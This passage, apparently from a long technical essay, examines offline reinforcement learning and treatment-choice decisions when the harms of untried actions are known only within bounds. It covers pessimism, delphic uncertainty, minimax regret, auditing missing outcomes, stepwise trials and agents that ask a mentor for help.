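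Choudhary and colleagues counted an action as supported in a given patient state only if it appeared there more than 20 times in the records. In the version that Alif and colleagues analysed, 2,238 of the 17,825 state-action combinations met this threshold. The benchmark's designers had to invent what happens next for the other 87%. By default, an unsupported action works like the average of the supported ones. Many learning programs require every action to be available in every state, and this rule meets that requirement without giving them real access to unsupported actions. The software also offers a rule under which any unsupported action kills the patient.

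The choice of rule can greatly change a policy's value. Alif and colleagues found that choosing treatments at random has a value of 0.780 under the averaging rule and 0.008 under the death rule. The clinicians' policy has a value of 0.782 under the averaging rule and 0.416 under the death rule. In the table, BCQ is an offline learning method, tested with and without a restriction to supported actions.

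| Policy | Chance of ever taking an unsupported action | Lower end (death rule) | Upper end with no hidden benefit (averaging rule) | Upper end with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only supported actions | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, restricted | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
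| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

Only about 12% of the clinicians' decisions are unsupported, but nearly half of their patients receive at least one. The lower end of 0.416 is so low mainly because the benchmark discards the results of any action used 20 or fewer times. More data would bring some of those actions over the threshold, but not the ones that clinicians never take. The low figure should not cast doubt on the clinicians, because the original records show how many of their patients survived, including those who had rare treatments.

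Alif and colleagues call a comparison certified if one policy's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. They used 20 learning methods to produce 50 policies from each of 50 simulated datasets, and compared them in pairs. They could certify 53.5% of the comparisons without further assumptions, and 72.9% assuming no hidden benefit. But almost all of these were between two policies that never leave the supported actions. Where at least one policy could leave them, the figures were 6.6% and 46.3%.

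The 46.3% is fragile, falling to 24.9% if we allow rare actions a tenth of the largest hidden benefit they could have. For the unrestricted BCQ policy, that tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival. Without the assumption that limits this benefit, we can't certify that any policy beats the clinicians, or even random treatment, because rare treatments might all be excellent. This seems a fair description of what the benchmark's data can establish, though hardly anyone would believe that no policy beats random treatment.

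### Checking the bounds against a known truth

Alif and colleagues also built benchmarks in the same way from a sepsis simulator whose workings they knew exactly. When they used the true probabilities for supported actions, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. The theorem guaranteed 110,330 of these. The other 41,907 relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit, so only these could have been wrong. The assumption suits this simulator because the physician in it usually chose the best action. In artificial problems designed to make rare actions beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that needed the assumption were wrong.

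A real benchmark has to estimate the probabilities for supported actions. When Alif and colleagues estimated them in the simulator, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Most of these errors were in comparisons between policies that took only supported actions, so they came from sampling error rather than missing actions. Valid 95% confidence sets contained the true probabilities, but the resulting intervals spanned 94% of the possible values on average and were too wide to certify any comparison.

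Hidden selection caused more errors. The simulated physician could see whether a patient had diabetes. When the benchmark left diabetes out, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it included everything. Leaving out blood glucose as well lowered the rate to 9.8%, so the size of the error is hard to predict. The intervals allow for any outcome of an unsupported action, but not for a supported action that worked only because the physician knew which patients to give it to.

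### Whether the caution was needed

A pessimistic learner mainly produces a policy. In the simplest case, as Jiang and Xie describe it, the learner calculates an interval for each action's value but uses only the lower ends. These are enough to choose a policy, but not to judge whether an avoided action was actually dangerous.

Take the earlier assumption that the drug would prevent a stroke in 8% of patients with score 9, and that its harm is twice as bad as a stroke. If the drug harms *h* patients in every 100, treating 100 patients is worth

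$$8-2h$$

prevented strokes. With *h* anywhere from 0 to 100, this lies between +8 and −192. A pessimistic learner compares −192 with the zero from doing nothing, and withholds the drug. It does the same if the true harm rate is 1%, when its caution costs the equivalent of six strokes per 100 patients, and if the true rate is 90%, when its caution saves 172.

The upper end of +8 is the most that patients could be losing by going untreated. If the drug prevented no strokes, the upper end would be zero, and withholding the drug could not be a mistake. A hospital therefore needs the upper end to know whether it could gain anything by finding out more. Under the four assumptions that put the harm rate at score 9 between 3% and 9%, the value of treating lies between +2 and −10, so treating could still be better or worse than withholding. Inferring a minimum harm rate of 4% from the doctors' refusals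 would lower the top of that range to zero, but that inference assumes the doctors were right to refuse.

In one version of their simulator, Alif and colleagues used a physician who rarely gave vasopressors even when they would have helped. The best policy confined to the supported actions scored 0.117 lower than the best policy overall, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge. With a near-optimal physician and the same amount of data, the difference was zero to three decimal places. The death rule gives every unsupported action a value of −1 in both cases, so the pessimistic values of those actions don't show which physician was too cautious.

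The benchmark also cannot show when caution makes a policy worse. Alif and colleagues prove that under both rules, some policy confined to supported actions is at least as good as every other policy, whatever the unsupported actions would really do.

### Why the gap at score 4 remains

A pessimistic learner's penalty shrinks as data accumulate, even for long sequences. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the standard version for *H* decisions, in which the penalty is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$. But the worst-case bounds stay just as wide if the demonstrators' habits don't change. The table keeps the proportions at score 4 fixed while the record grows, and both columns include an allowance for sampling error.

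| Patients in the record | Pessimistic harm rate | Worst-case upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 21.9% |
| Unlimited | 2.0% | 21.6% |

Even with unlimited data, the two columns are 19.6 percentage points apart, because the penalty covers only sampling error. In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) similarly distinguish pessimism, which normally guards against statistical uncertainty, from their own bounds, whose width depends on how much hidden selection the analyst allows. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also treats poor coverage and hidden selection as separate problems that need complementary remedies.

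### Penalising disagreement between models

A learner could guard against both problems with a penalty that grows with hidden selection and does not shrink as data accumulates. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) constructed such a penalty from "compatible worlds" in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. A compatible world specifies the hidden information, how the demonstrators used it and how it affected outcomes, in a way that reproduces the recorded data. Different worlds can fit the data equally well but imply different outcomes for a new policy.

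The two models of the doctors' choices at score 4, under which treating everyone would harm 2% or 7.6% of patients, disagree in this way. Pace and colleagues measure such disagreement by its variance. If *w* stands for a world and *Q* for the estimated value of an action, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Q)=E_w\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q\mid w)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_w\big(E[Q\mid w]\big).$$

The first term comes from chance in the outcomes and from limited data. The second is the delphic uncertainty, which remains even with unlimited data. The learner subtracts a multiple λ of it from the value it is learning:

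$$Q'_{\text{target}}(s,a)=Q_{\text{target}}(s,a)-\lambda\operatorname{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big).$$

Pace and colleagues added this penalty to conservative Q-learning, which already guards against poor coverage. To approximate the set of worlds, they trained 10 or 15 models, depending on the dataset. Each model infers a hidden variable from a patient's whole history, then uses it to predict the doctors' choices and the outcomes. The models differ in the number of dimensions and the assumed distribution of the hidden variable.

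They first tested the method on a version of the same sepsis simulator, hiding the patients' diabetes from the learner but not from the simulated doctor. Delphic uncertainty rose as the doctor relied more on diabetes, and did not fall with more data. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes. In one setting with strong hidden selection, the new method scored 54.9 out of 100, compared with 31.1 for ordinary conservative Q-learning and 38.5 for imitating the doctor. A learner that could experiment in the simulator scored 67.8.

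The gains were smaller on real records. Pace and colleagues used data from more than 33,000 intensive-care stays in Switzerland and hid up to 14 recorded variables, such as age and diagnosis, from the learner. They then used those variables to evaluate the policies it learned. With all 14 hidden, the new method scored 62.2 and conservative Q-learning scored 59.3. With none hidden, conservative Q-learning scored slightly higher, 68.2 against 67.6. This evaluation corrects for the hidden variables but not for anything the hospital never recorded.

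Six clinicians also compared suggested treatments for simulated patients without knowing where the suggestions came from. They preferred the new method's choices to those of a program that imitated doctors when much of the information was missing, but preferred the imitation program's choices when they could see more. The clinicians were judging treatments that nobody carried out, but their preferences are consistent with the other results, in which the penalty was most useful when a lot was hidden.

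### The worlds nobody tried

A delphic penalty depends on which models the researchers train. In the drug example, the two models' harm rates of 2% and 7.6% have a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points if we weight them equally. A third model, in which the drug would harm all 200 untreated patients, fits the record just as well and gives a harm rate of 21.6%. Including it raises the standard deviation to 8.2 points. Worst-case bounds allow for all three models, even if the researchers train only the first two.

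Pace and colleagues added models until the average uncertainty stabilized. This is some evidence that more models of the same kind would change little, but it doesn't show what other kinds would do. Networks of similar design can all make the same mistake, as Howe's deep ensembles did. Pace and colleagues say that the best way to approximate the full set of compatible worlds remains an open question.

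Unlike a bound, the penalty does not guarantee that the true value lies above the penalised estimate. The learner's degree of caution depends on λ, which Pace and colleagues chose from four values by estimated performance on held-out data. If the evaluation also lacks the hidden variables, the same hidden selection can bias that performance estimate. The method's practical advantage is that it works with hundreds of recorded variables and long sequences, for which worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful.

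### Putting the worst case inside the learner

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim took the more literal approach of building worst-case bounds into the learning rule. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they replace the usual value of an action with

$$\underline Q(s,a)=P(a\mid s)\,T(s,a)+\big(1-P(a\mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\underline V(s')\Big).$$

Here $P(a\mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took action *a* in situation *s*, and *T* is the ordinary learning target, calculated from the cases where they took it. For the other cases, the formula uses the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$, followed by the worst possible next situation. For the drug at score 4, this gives Manski's upper bound of 21.6%.

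A learner that follows this rule tends to favour whatever the demonstrators did most. In the earlier example, the worst-case rate of bad outcomes at score 4 was 81% with nobody treated and 21.6% with everybody treated. The learner would therefore give the drug to everyone, including the patients the doctors had deliberately left untreated.

The researchers tested the method on 12 Atari video games, masking part of the screen for the learner but not for the demonstrator. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the method averaged 1.04, while standard deep Q-learning averaged 0.10 on the same kind of demonstrations. Because the standard learner had no pessimism of any kind, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dealing with hidden selection and how much an ordinary pessimistic method would have achieved. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning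 with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024) argues that researchers need shared tests for comparing methods that deal with hidden selection.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou avoid the full worst case by limiting how much hidden information can change the odds that demonstrators take an action. Γ is a similar limit, but on the odds of harm. Their learner takes the worst value within the limit at every step. In a simulation with five decisions, an aggressive treatment helped some patients and hurt others, and only the simulated doctors knew which. An ordinary learner always chose the aggressive treatment and averaged −2.34. With the limit set to a factor of 3, their learner averaged −1.86. Adding the patient's previous state to the recorded situation raised this to −1.64. Always choosing a moderate treatment would have averaged 0, so the method removed only part of the error.

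To choose the limit for real sepsis records, they left out each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the odds of treatment changed. Most changes were by a factor of less than 1.5. As they raised the limit to guard against more hidden selection, the learned policy left fewer patients untreated and used vasopressors more. The method requires hidden information to depend on the past only through what the record contains. A patient's unrecorded medical history would usually violate this requirement.

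For single decisions, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for a policy's worst-case value and worst-case improvement under the same kind of limit. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes a data-efficient way to estimate the tightest such bounds.

Sometimes the record reveals enough about the hidden information to remove the gap. *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses past and current observations as proxies for a hidden state. In the drug example, recorded walking speed might be one proxy for frailty. If the proxies are good enough, they determine the value of every policy the learner considers, and pessimism is needed only for sampling error. The learner's loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of recorded sequences,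 if the data cover the best policy. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) combines pessimism with a similar correction. Bruns-Smith and Zhou caution that the proxy approach depends on assumptions about the hidden state that nobody can verify.

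## Deciding and collecting evidence when harm is known only within bounds

A hospital has to decide whether to treat its patients even if it knows the drug's harm only within a range. Suppose the harm is death, and that among patients with score 9 the drug would prevent 6 deaths per 100 from their illness. The smoothness limit alone implies that the drug would cause between 0 and 9 deaths per 100 of these patients. Treating all of them could therefore result in as many as 6 fewer deaths per 100 or as many as 3 more.

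### Worst cases, regrets and averages

The most cautious rule, which economists call maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. Treating everyone could cause 3 extra deaths per 100 people, and withholding the drug causes none compared with current practice, so the hospital withholds it.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available to someone who knew the true harm rate. Withholding the drug has a largest regret of 6, which occurs if the drug is harmless. Treating everyone has a largest regret of 3, which occurs if the harm rate is 9%. A hospital that follows this rule and must treat either everyone or no one therefore treats everyone.

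If the hospital can divide its patients at random and treat a share *a* of them, its regret is 6(1 − *a*) if the drug is harmless and 3*a* if the harm rate is 9%. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens when *a* is two thirds. The largest regret is then 2. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give the general formula. If the gain from treating everyone lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number *u*, the share is

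$$\frac{u}{u-\ell}=\frac{6}{6+3}=\frac23.$$

A hospital could instead assign probabilities to the possible harm rates and use the average. If every rate from 0% to 9% is equally likely, the average is 4.5%, and treating everyone saves 1.5 lives per 100. But those probabilities don't come from the record, and someone who thought the higher rates were more likely could reach the opposite decision.

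The answers depend heavily on the range:

| Basis for the range at score 9 | Harm rate | Best worst case | Least regret, all or nothing | Least regret, share treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assumptions | 0% to 100% | Withhold | Withhold | 6% |
| Smoothness | 0% to 9% | Withhold | Treat | 67% |
| Smoothness, and harm rises with the score | 3% to 9% | Withhold | Either | 50% |
| Smoothness, after a trial at score 8 finds 3% | 1% to 5% | Treat | Treat | 100% |

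If the doctors knew the drug's benefit and counted all deaths equally, their refusals would mean they believed the harm rate was above 6%. A hospital that trusts that belief should withhold the drug under any of these rules.

### The case for each rule

Choosing the best worst case guarantees that the hospital does no worse than it does now. This suits people who think that causing a death is much worse than failing to prevent one. But the rule gives no weight to what patients lose when the hospital withholds a drug. The hospital would withhold a drug that prevented 8.9 deaths per 100, because it could cause 9.

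The rule can also make evidence useless. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if a policymaker chooses a plan before seeing the data, a plan with the best worst case is often to keep the status quo regardless of the data. Under any other plan, the policymaker could adopt the new policy when it is harmful. A hospital can avoid ignoring the data by waiting for them and then applying the rule only to the harm rates that remain possible, as in the last row of the table. Manski (2019), in *Statistical inference for statistical decisions*, calls this an as-if decision because the hospital treats the estimated range as if it were exact.

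Minimising regret accounts for both kinds of mistake, which seems right when either can kill patients. But it can lead to strange decisions when the range is very wide. With no assumptions, the hospital would give the drug to 6% of patients, although the drug might kill all of them. The all-or-nothing answer also switches from treating everyone to treating nobody if the hospital gives a death caused by the drug over a third more weight than a death from the illness.

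Dividing patients at random creates a trial whose results can inform the next decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that policymakers may still be reluctant to give a policy to only a fraction of the population, so the researchers look for the minimax-regret rule that does so least often. In one of their examples, which resembles the drug problem, a government extrapolates a policy's effect from other countries, using a limit on how much the effect can differ between similar countries. If that limit allows the effect to differ from that in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret. Given the same data, these rules can recommend giving the policy to different shares of the population.

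A policymaker also can't easily narrow the choice by discarding bad rules. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under conditions like these, for any rule, however odd, no alternative does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. The minimax rule also depends on how regret is measured. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that with squared regret, this rule always treats a fraction of the population, however narrow the range.

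Regret rules can also discard the doctors' knowledge. Manski gives a formula for choosing between two treatments when some outcomes are missing. At score 4, worst-case bounds put the drug's effect on bad outcomes between a reduction of 79.4 percentage points and an increase of 20.6, and the formula would have the hospital treat 79.4% of patients. The doctors already treat 80%, but they may be choosing the patients whom the drug is least likely to hurt, while the formula assigns treatment by lottery. The doctors' choices led to bad outcomes in 26 of 1,000 patients (16 harmed by the drug and 10 untreated), and the number under a lottery is unknown.

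In the same setting, Manski shows that data on one randomly chosen patient per treatment give as low a maximum regret as data on everybody. This result is hard to accept as a guide to collecting evidence.

The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for caution only when the cautious choice is easier to undo. Death from the drug and death from the illness are both irreversible, and the hospital can change its policy next year in either case. By contrast, an organism that spreads by itself can still be released later if people hold back now, but it may be impossible to recall once released. Choosing the option with the best worst case is more attractive here. Dividing the population doesn't help, because an organism released in two thirds of the country may soon spread to the rest.

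### Changing an existing rule only where it is safe

A record often shows how well current practice works, even if it can't show how well the alternatives would. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, where they use data from a field experiment with 1,891 cases to study risk scores that help American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. One score flags defendants with at least 4 points as at risk of committing a new violent crime. Because the rule is deterministic, there is no overlap. The data never show, for example, what happens when a defendant with 5 points isn't flagged.

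Their method extrapolates from the cases on one side of the threshold to those on the other, within assumed limits, and then chooses the rule with the best worst case. Because the data show the results of the existing rule, this is the same as minimising the largest possible regret relative to that rule. The method keeps the existing rule unless a new one is at least as good in every case the assumptions allow. Unlike the regret in the drug example, this regret doesn't count the benefits people miss if a better rule exists.

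The results depended on how bad a violent crime was assumed to be relative to a flag. A flag counts as bad because it may lead a judge to detain someone who would have done no harm. In a 2022 draft of the paper, when a crime was treated as 1 to 11 times as bad as a flag, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to 6, which reduced the number of flagged defendants by 95%. Above that range, it kept the existing threshold. When the method could instead change the points for each risk factor, it returned to the existing rule once a crime was treated as 5 times as bad as a flag.

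The switch at 11 implies that, in the worst case, removing 100 flags would lead to about nine more violent crimes. Many people would consider a violent crime far more than 11 times as bad as a flag, and for them the method recommends keeping the existing threshold. This means only that the data and assumptions can't guarantee an improvement, so the existing threshold may not be a good one.

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, apply a similar idea to sequences of decisions. Their method changes current practice only where an action appears in the record often enough and its results were at least as good as the average in that situation. Elsewhere it leaves decisions to whoever makes them now. This produces a short list of changes that a clinician can review. Unlike a penalty based on counts, the method can also keep a common, successful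 action that leads to many rare situations.

At score 9, this method would leave the decision to the doctors. At score 4, it would recommend the drug for everyone, because the 800 patients who took it did better on average than the 200 who didn't. Its guarantee doesn't cover hidden selection, although a doctor reviewing the change might notice the mistake. A silent trial, in which a computer records the new policy's recommendations but nobody acts on them, would show how often doctors disagree with the policy, but not what would happen to the untreated patients if they took the drug.

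### Recovering outcomes that already exist

Some missing outcomes are in someone else's records. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that doesn't know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere for care. An audit can recover those outcomes, perhaps by linking two sets of records, but it can't recover the effect of the drug on a patient who never took it.

If an audit is expensive, the hospital has to choose which cases to trace. Mansouri proves that, to reduce ambiguity about a given model's large errors as cheaply as possible, an auditor should start with the cases that have the highest value of

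$$\frac{(\overline p-\underline p)\,|d|}{\kappa}.$$

Here $\underline p$ and $\overline p$ are the lowest and highest probabilities of a bad outcome that the sensitivity parameter Γ allows. The number *d* is how much the outcome would change the part of the model's loss above a chosen cutoff, and κ is the cost of learning the outcome. The formula measures how much ambiguity an auditor can remove per unit of cost. The auditor can calculate this ratio before seeing the outcome.

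For an ordinary harm rate, a bad outcome always counts as one harm, so *d* is 1. Suppose some patients took the drug and then moved away. In one group, the drug harmed 2% of those who stayed, and in another it harmed 20%. With Γ at 5, the possible rates among the missing patients run from 0.4% to 9.3% in the first group and from 4.8% to 55.6% in the second. Tracing a missing patient in the second group removes almost six times as much ambiguity, so the hospital should start there unless tracing each patient costs almost six times as much.

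Mansouri tested the rule on the loan data, using 53,367 loans and 20 versions of the data that each selectively hid about 55% of the outcomes. The target was the worst 5% of a default model's losses. After recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes, his rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity. Choosing at random removed 16%, and choosing the cases whose outcomes were least likely to be visible removed 9%.

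Three other rules removed none. One chose the loans the model was least certain about, a common approach in machine learning. But if the model gives a 50% chance of default, its squared error is 0.25 whether or not the borrower defaults, so the auditor learns nothing about the size of the error from the outcome.

In a second experiment, Mansouri retrained the model after each batch of recovered outcomes. The median width of the estimated range for its tail loss fell from 0.097 to 0.035 with his rule and to 0.067 with random choice. On loans held back for testing, his rule gave a slightly lower tail loss (0.854 against 0.868) but a slightly higher average loss (0.136 against 0.135).

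These are good results for an audit with a limited budget, but the tests set Γ to 3, the same value used to hide the outcomes. In practice, an auditor also needs to check Γ. Cases chosen for their ambiguity are poorly suited to that because they may not resemble the other hidden cases, so it would be sensible to choose part of the sample at random.

### Small trials at the edge of current practice

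Learning about an action that nobody has taken usually requires someone to take it. The hospital could start with patients similar to those it already understands. The trial at score 6 found a harm rate of 3%, so under the smoothness limit the rate at score 7 is at most 5%. If the drug also prevents 6 deaths per 100 at score 7, a trial there should prevent more deaths than it causes, even in the worst case.

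If the harm rate at score 7 turns out to be 4% or less, the limit at score 8 is at most 6%, and the hospital can run a trial there without expecting a net loss of life. If the rate at score 7 is 5%, the limit at score 8 is 7%, and the hospital would have to stop or accept some risk. The hospital could reach score 9 in this way without ever running a trial that, under its assumptions, might do more harm than good on average.

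These steps require many patients because of sampling error. If the drug killed 3% of treated patients at score 7, the hospital would need about 1,500 of them to bring the upper end of the 95% confidence interval down to 4%. The drug would have killed about 45 of these patients and saved about 90.

The assumption about smoothness could also be wrong. If the harm rate jumps to 40% above some score, the first patients beyond it will be in much greater danger than anyone expected. The hospital can limit the damage by treating a few patients at a time. If it stops when at least two of the first ten die from the drug, it would stop 95% of the time at a harm rate of 40%, and only 3% of the time at a harm rate of 3%. This protection works only if the harm appears quickly. If patients die two years after treatment, hundreds more may have taken the drug in the meantime.

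At score 4, the edge of current practice is a matter of judgement instead of kidney function. The hospital could ask the doctors to identify the patients they think the drug would endanger, and randomise the others whom they would normally leave untreated. Suppose the doctors veto 50 of the 200 untreated patients, and a trial finds a harm rate of 6% among patients like the other 150. The harm from treating all 1,000 patients then lies between 2.5% and 7.5%, instead of between 1.6% and 21.6%. (A bolder doctor can provide similar evidence without a trial.)

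The remaining width comes entirely from the 50 vetoed patients. The hospital may never need to know how they would do on the drug, because it can give the drug to everyone else. The estimated harm rate among the patients it treats is then 25 out of 950, or 2.6%.

### Simulators and their omissions

A simulator lets people try dangerous actions without hurting anyone, but its results are accurate only if its model of the danger is. If harm jumps above score 7 and the model leaves this out, more runs won't reveal the jump. Learned models that produce synthetic unsafe trajectories have the same weakness away from their training data.

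Simulators are more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. Engineers can reasonably simulate a car hitting a wall because they can measure the materials and test the physics separately. They would have much more trouble predicting how pedestrians will react to an unfamiliar machine. A simulator should at least reproduce existing results, though several conflicting models may pass that test.

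Training a system in a laboratory has a similar limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a sufficiently general system will eventually meet situations that its laboratory didn't contain. Machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in such situations, so a system trained in a safe laboratory still needs safeguards after it leaves.

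### Asking a supervisor in unfamiliar situations

One safeguard is to let the system ask for help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to recognise states they couldn't escape without assistance, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. The agents learned to avoid these states and to ask for help if they entered one. This works when a person can undo what happened, for example by picking the object up again.

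Plaut, Zhu and Russell study irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. The goal is for the agent to become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

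They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if similar situations carry similar risks. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and the wrong action's risk averages 1 in 40,000. The agent has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

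The task becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. The agent must be given the kinds of pattern to consider, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations. The algorithm uses a standard learning method to predict what the mentor would do. If the mentor has not already taken that action in a similar enough situation, the agent asks for help. The agent rarely predicts wrongly, and when it does, the danger is limited because the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the proportion of rounds in which the agent asks for help approach zero.

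*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to sequences in which one action can permanently change what is possible later. In its example, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Other researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error, that someone resets it from time to time, or that it already knows which actions are safe. If the agent has a mentor and the assumption about similar situations holds, its average reward approaches the mentor's without any of these other assumptions.

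The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With *n* features and *T* rounds, the bounds on the proportion of rounds with a question and on the extra risk of catastrophe both shrink roughly in proportion to

$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

After a million rounds, this is about 0.03 with one feature and 0.53 with ten. These figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and real performance could be better than the bounds. But a patient's record can easily contain ten features, and the theory then guarantees little independence or extra safety.

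The assumption about similar situations also resembles the smoothness limit and can fail in the same way. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, a system that compares only their sizes will wrongly treat the second spot as familiar. The agent can work without knowing *L*, but it needs a good way to recognise unfamiliar cases.

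Asking for help prevents harm without measuring it. At score 9, the agent would ask the doctors and learn from them to withhold the drug, but nobody would find out whether the drug harms 1% or 90% of these patients. The 2024 paper allows for a mentor who makes mistakes, but its guarantee compares the agent only with that mentor.

### Harms too grave to test

Direct testing is unacceptable when even one accident would be too many. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses without an accident. If the risk is actually 1 in 1,000, those uses will cause about three accidents on average. Setting a lower bound than 1 in 1,000 requires more uses, but if the true risk equals that bound, the expected number of accidents is still about three. That may be tolerable if the accident is a rash, but not if it could start an epidemic.

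The number of people in a trial is also a poor measure of its danger if the harm can spread to others. A drug trial with ten volunteers puts roughly ten people at risk, and they can agree to it, but an experiment with a contagious organism in a single laboratory may endanger people who have never heard of it. Stopping the experiment after the first accident offers little protection if that accident let the organism escape.

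For harms like these, researchers can test parts of the system, study near misses, or try a weaker version, such as a related organism that can't spread. Each requires an assumption about how the test relates to the real danger. If no credible assumption gives an acceptable upper limit, the strongest argument is for choosing the option with the least bad worst case and giving up the benefit. A supervisor can reduce the risk only if they are extremely reliable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.
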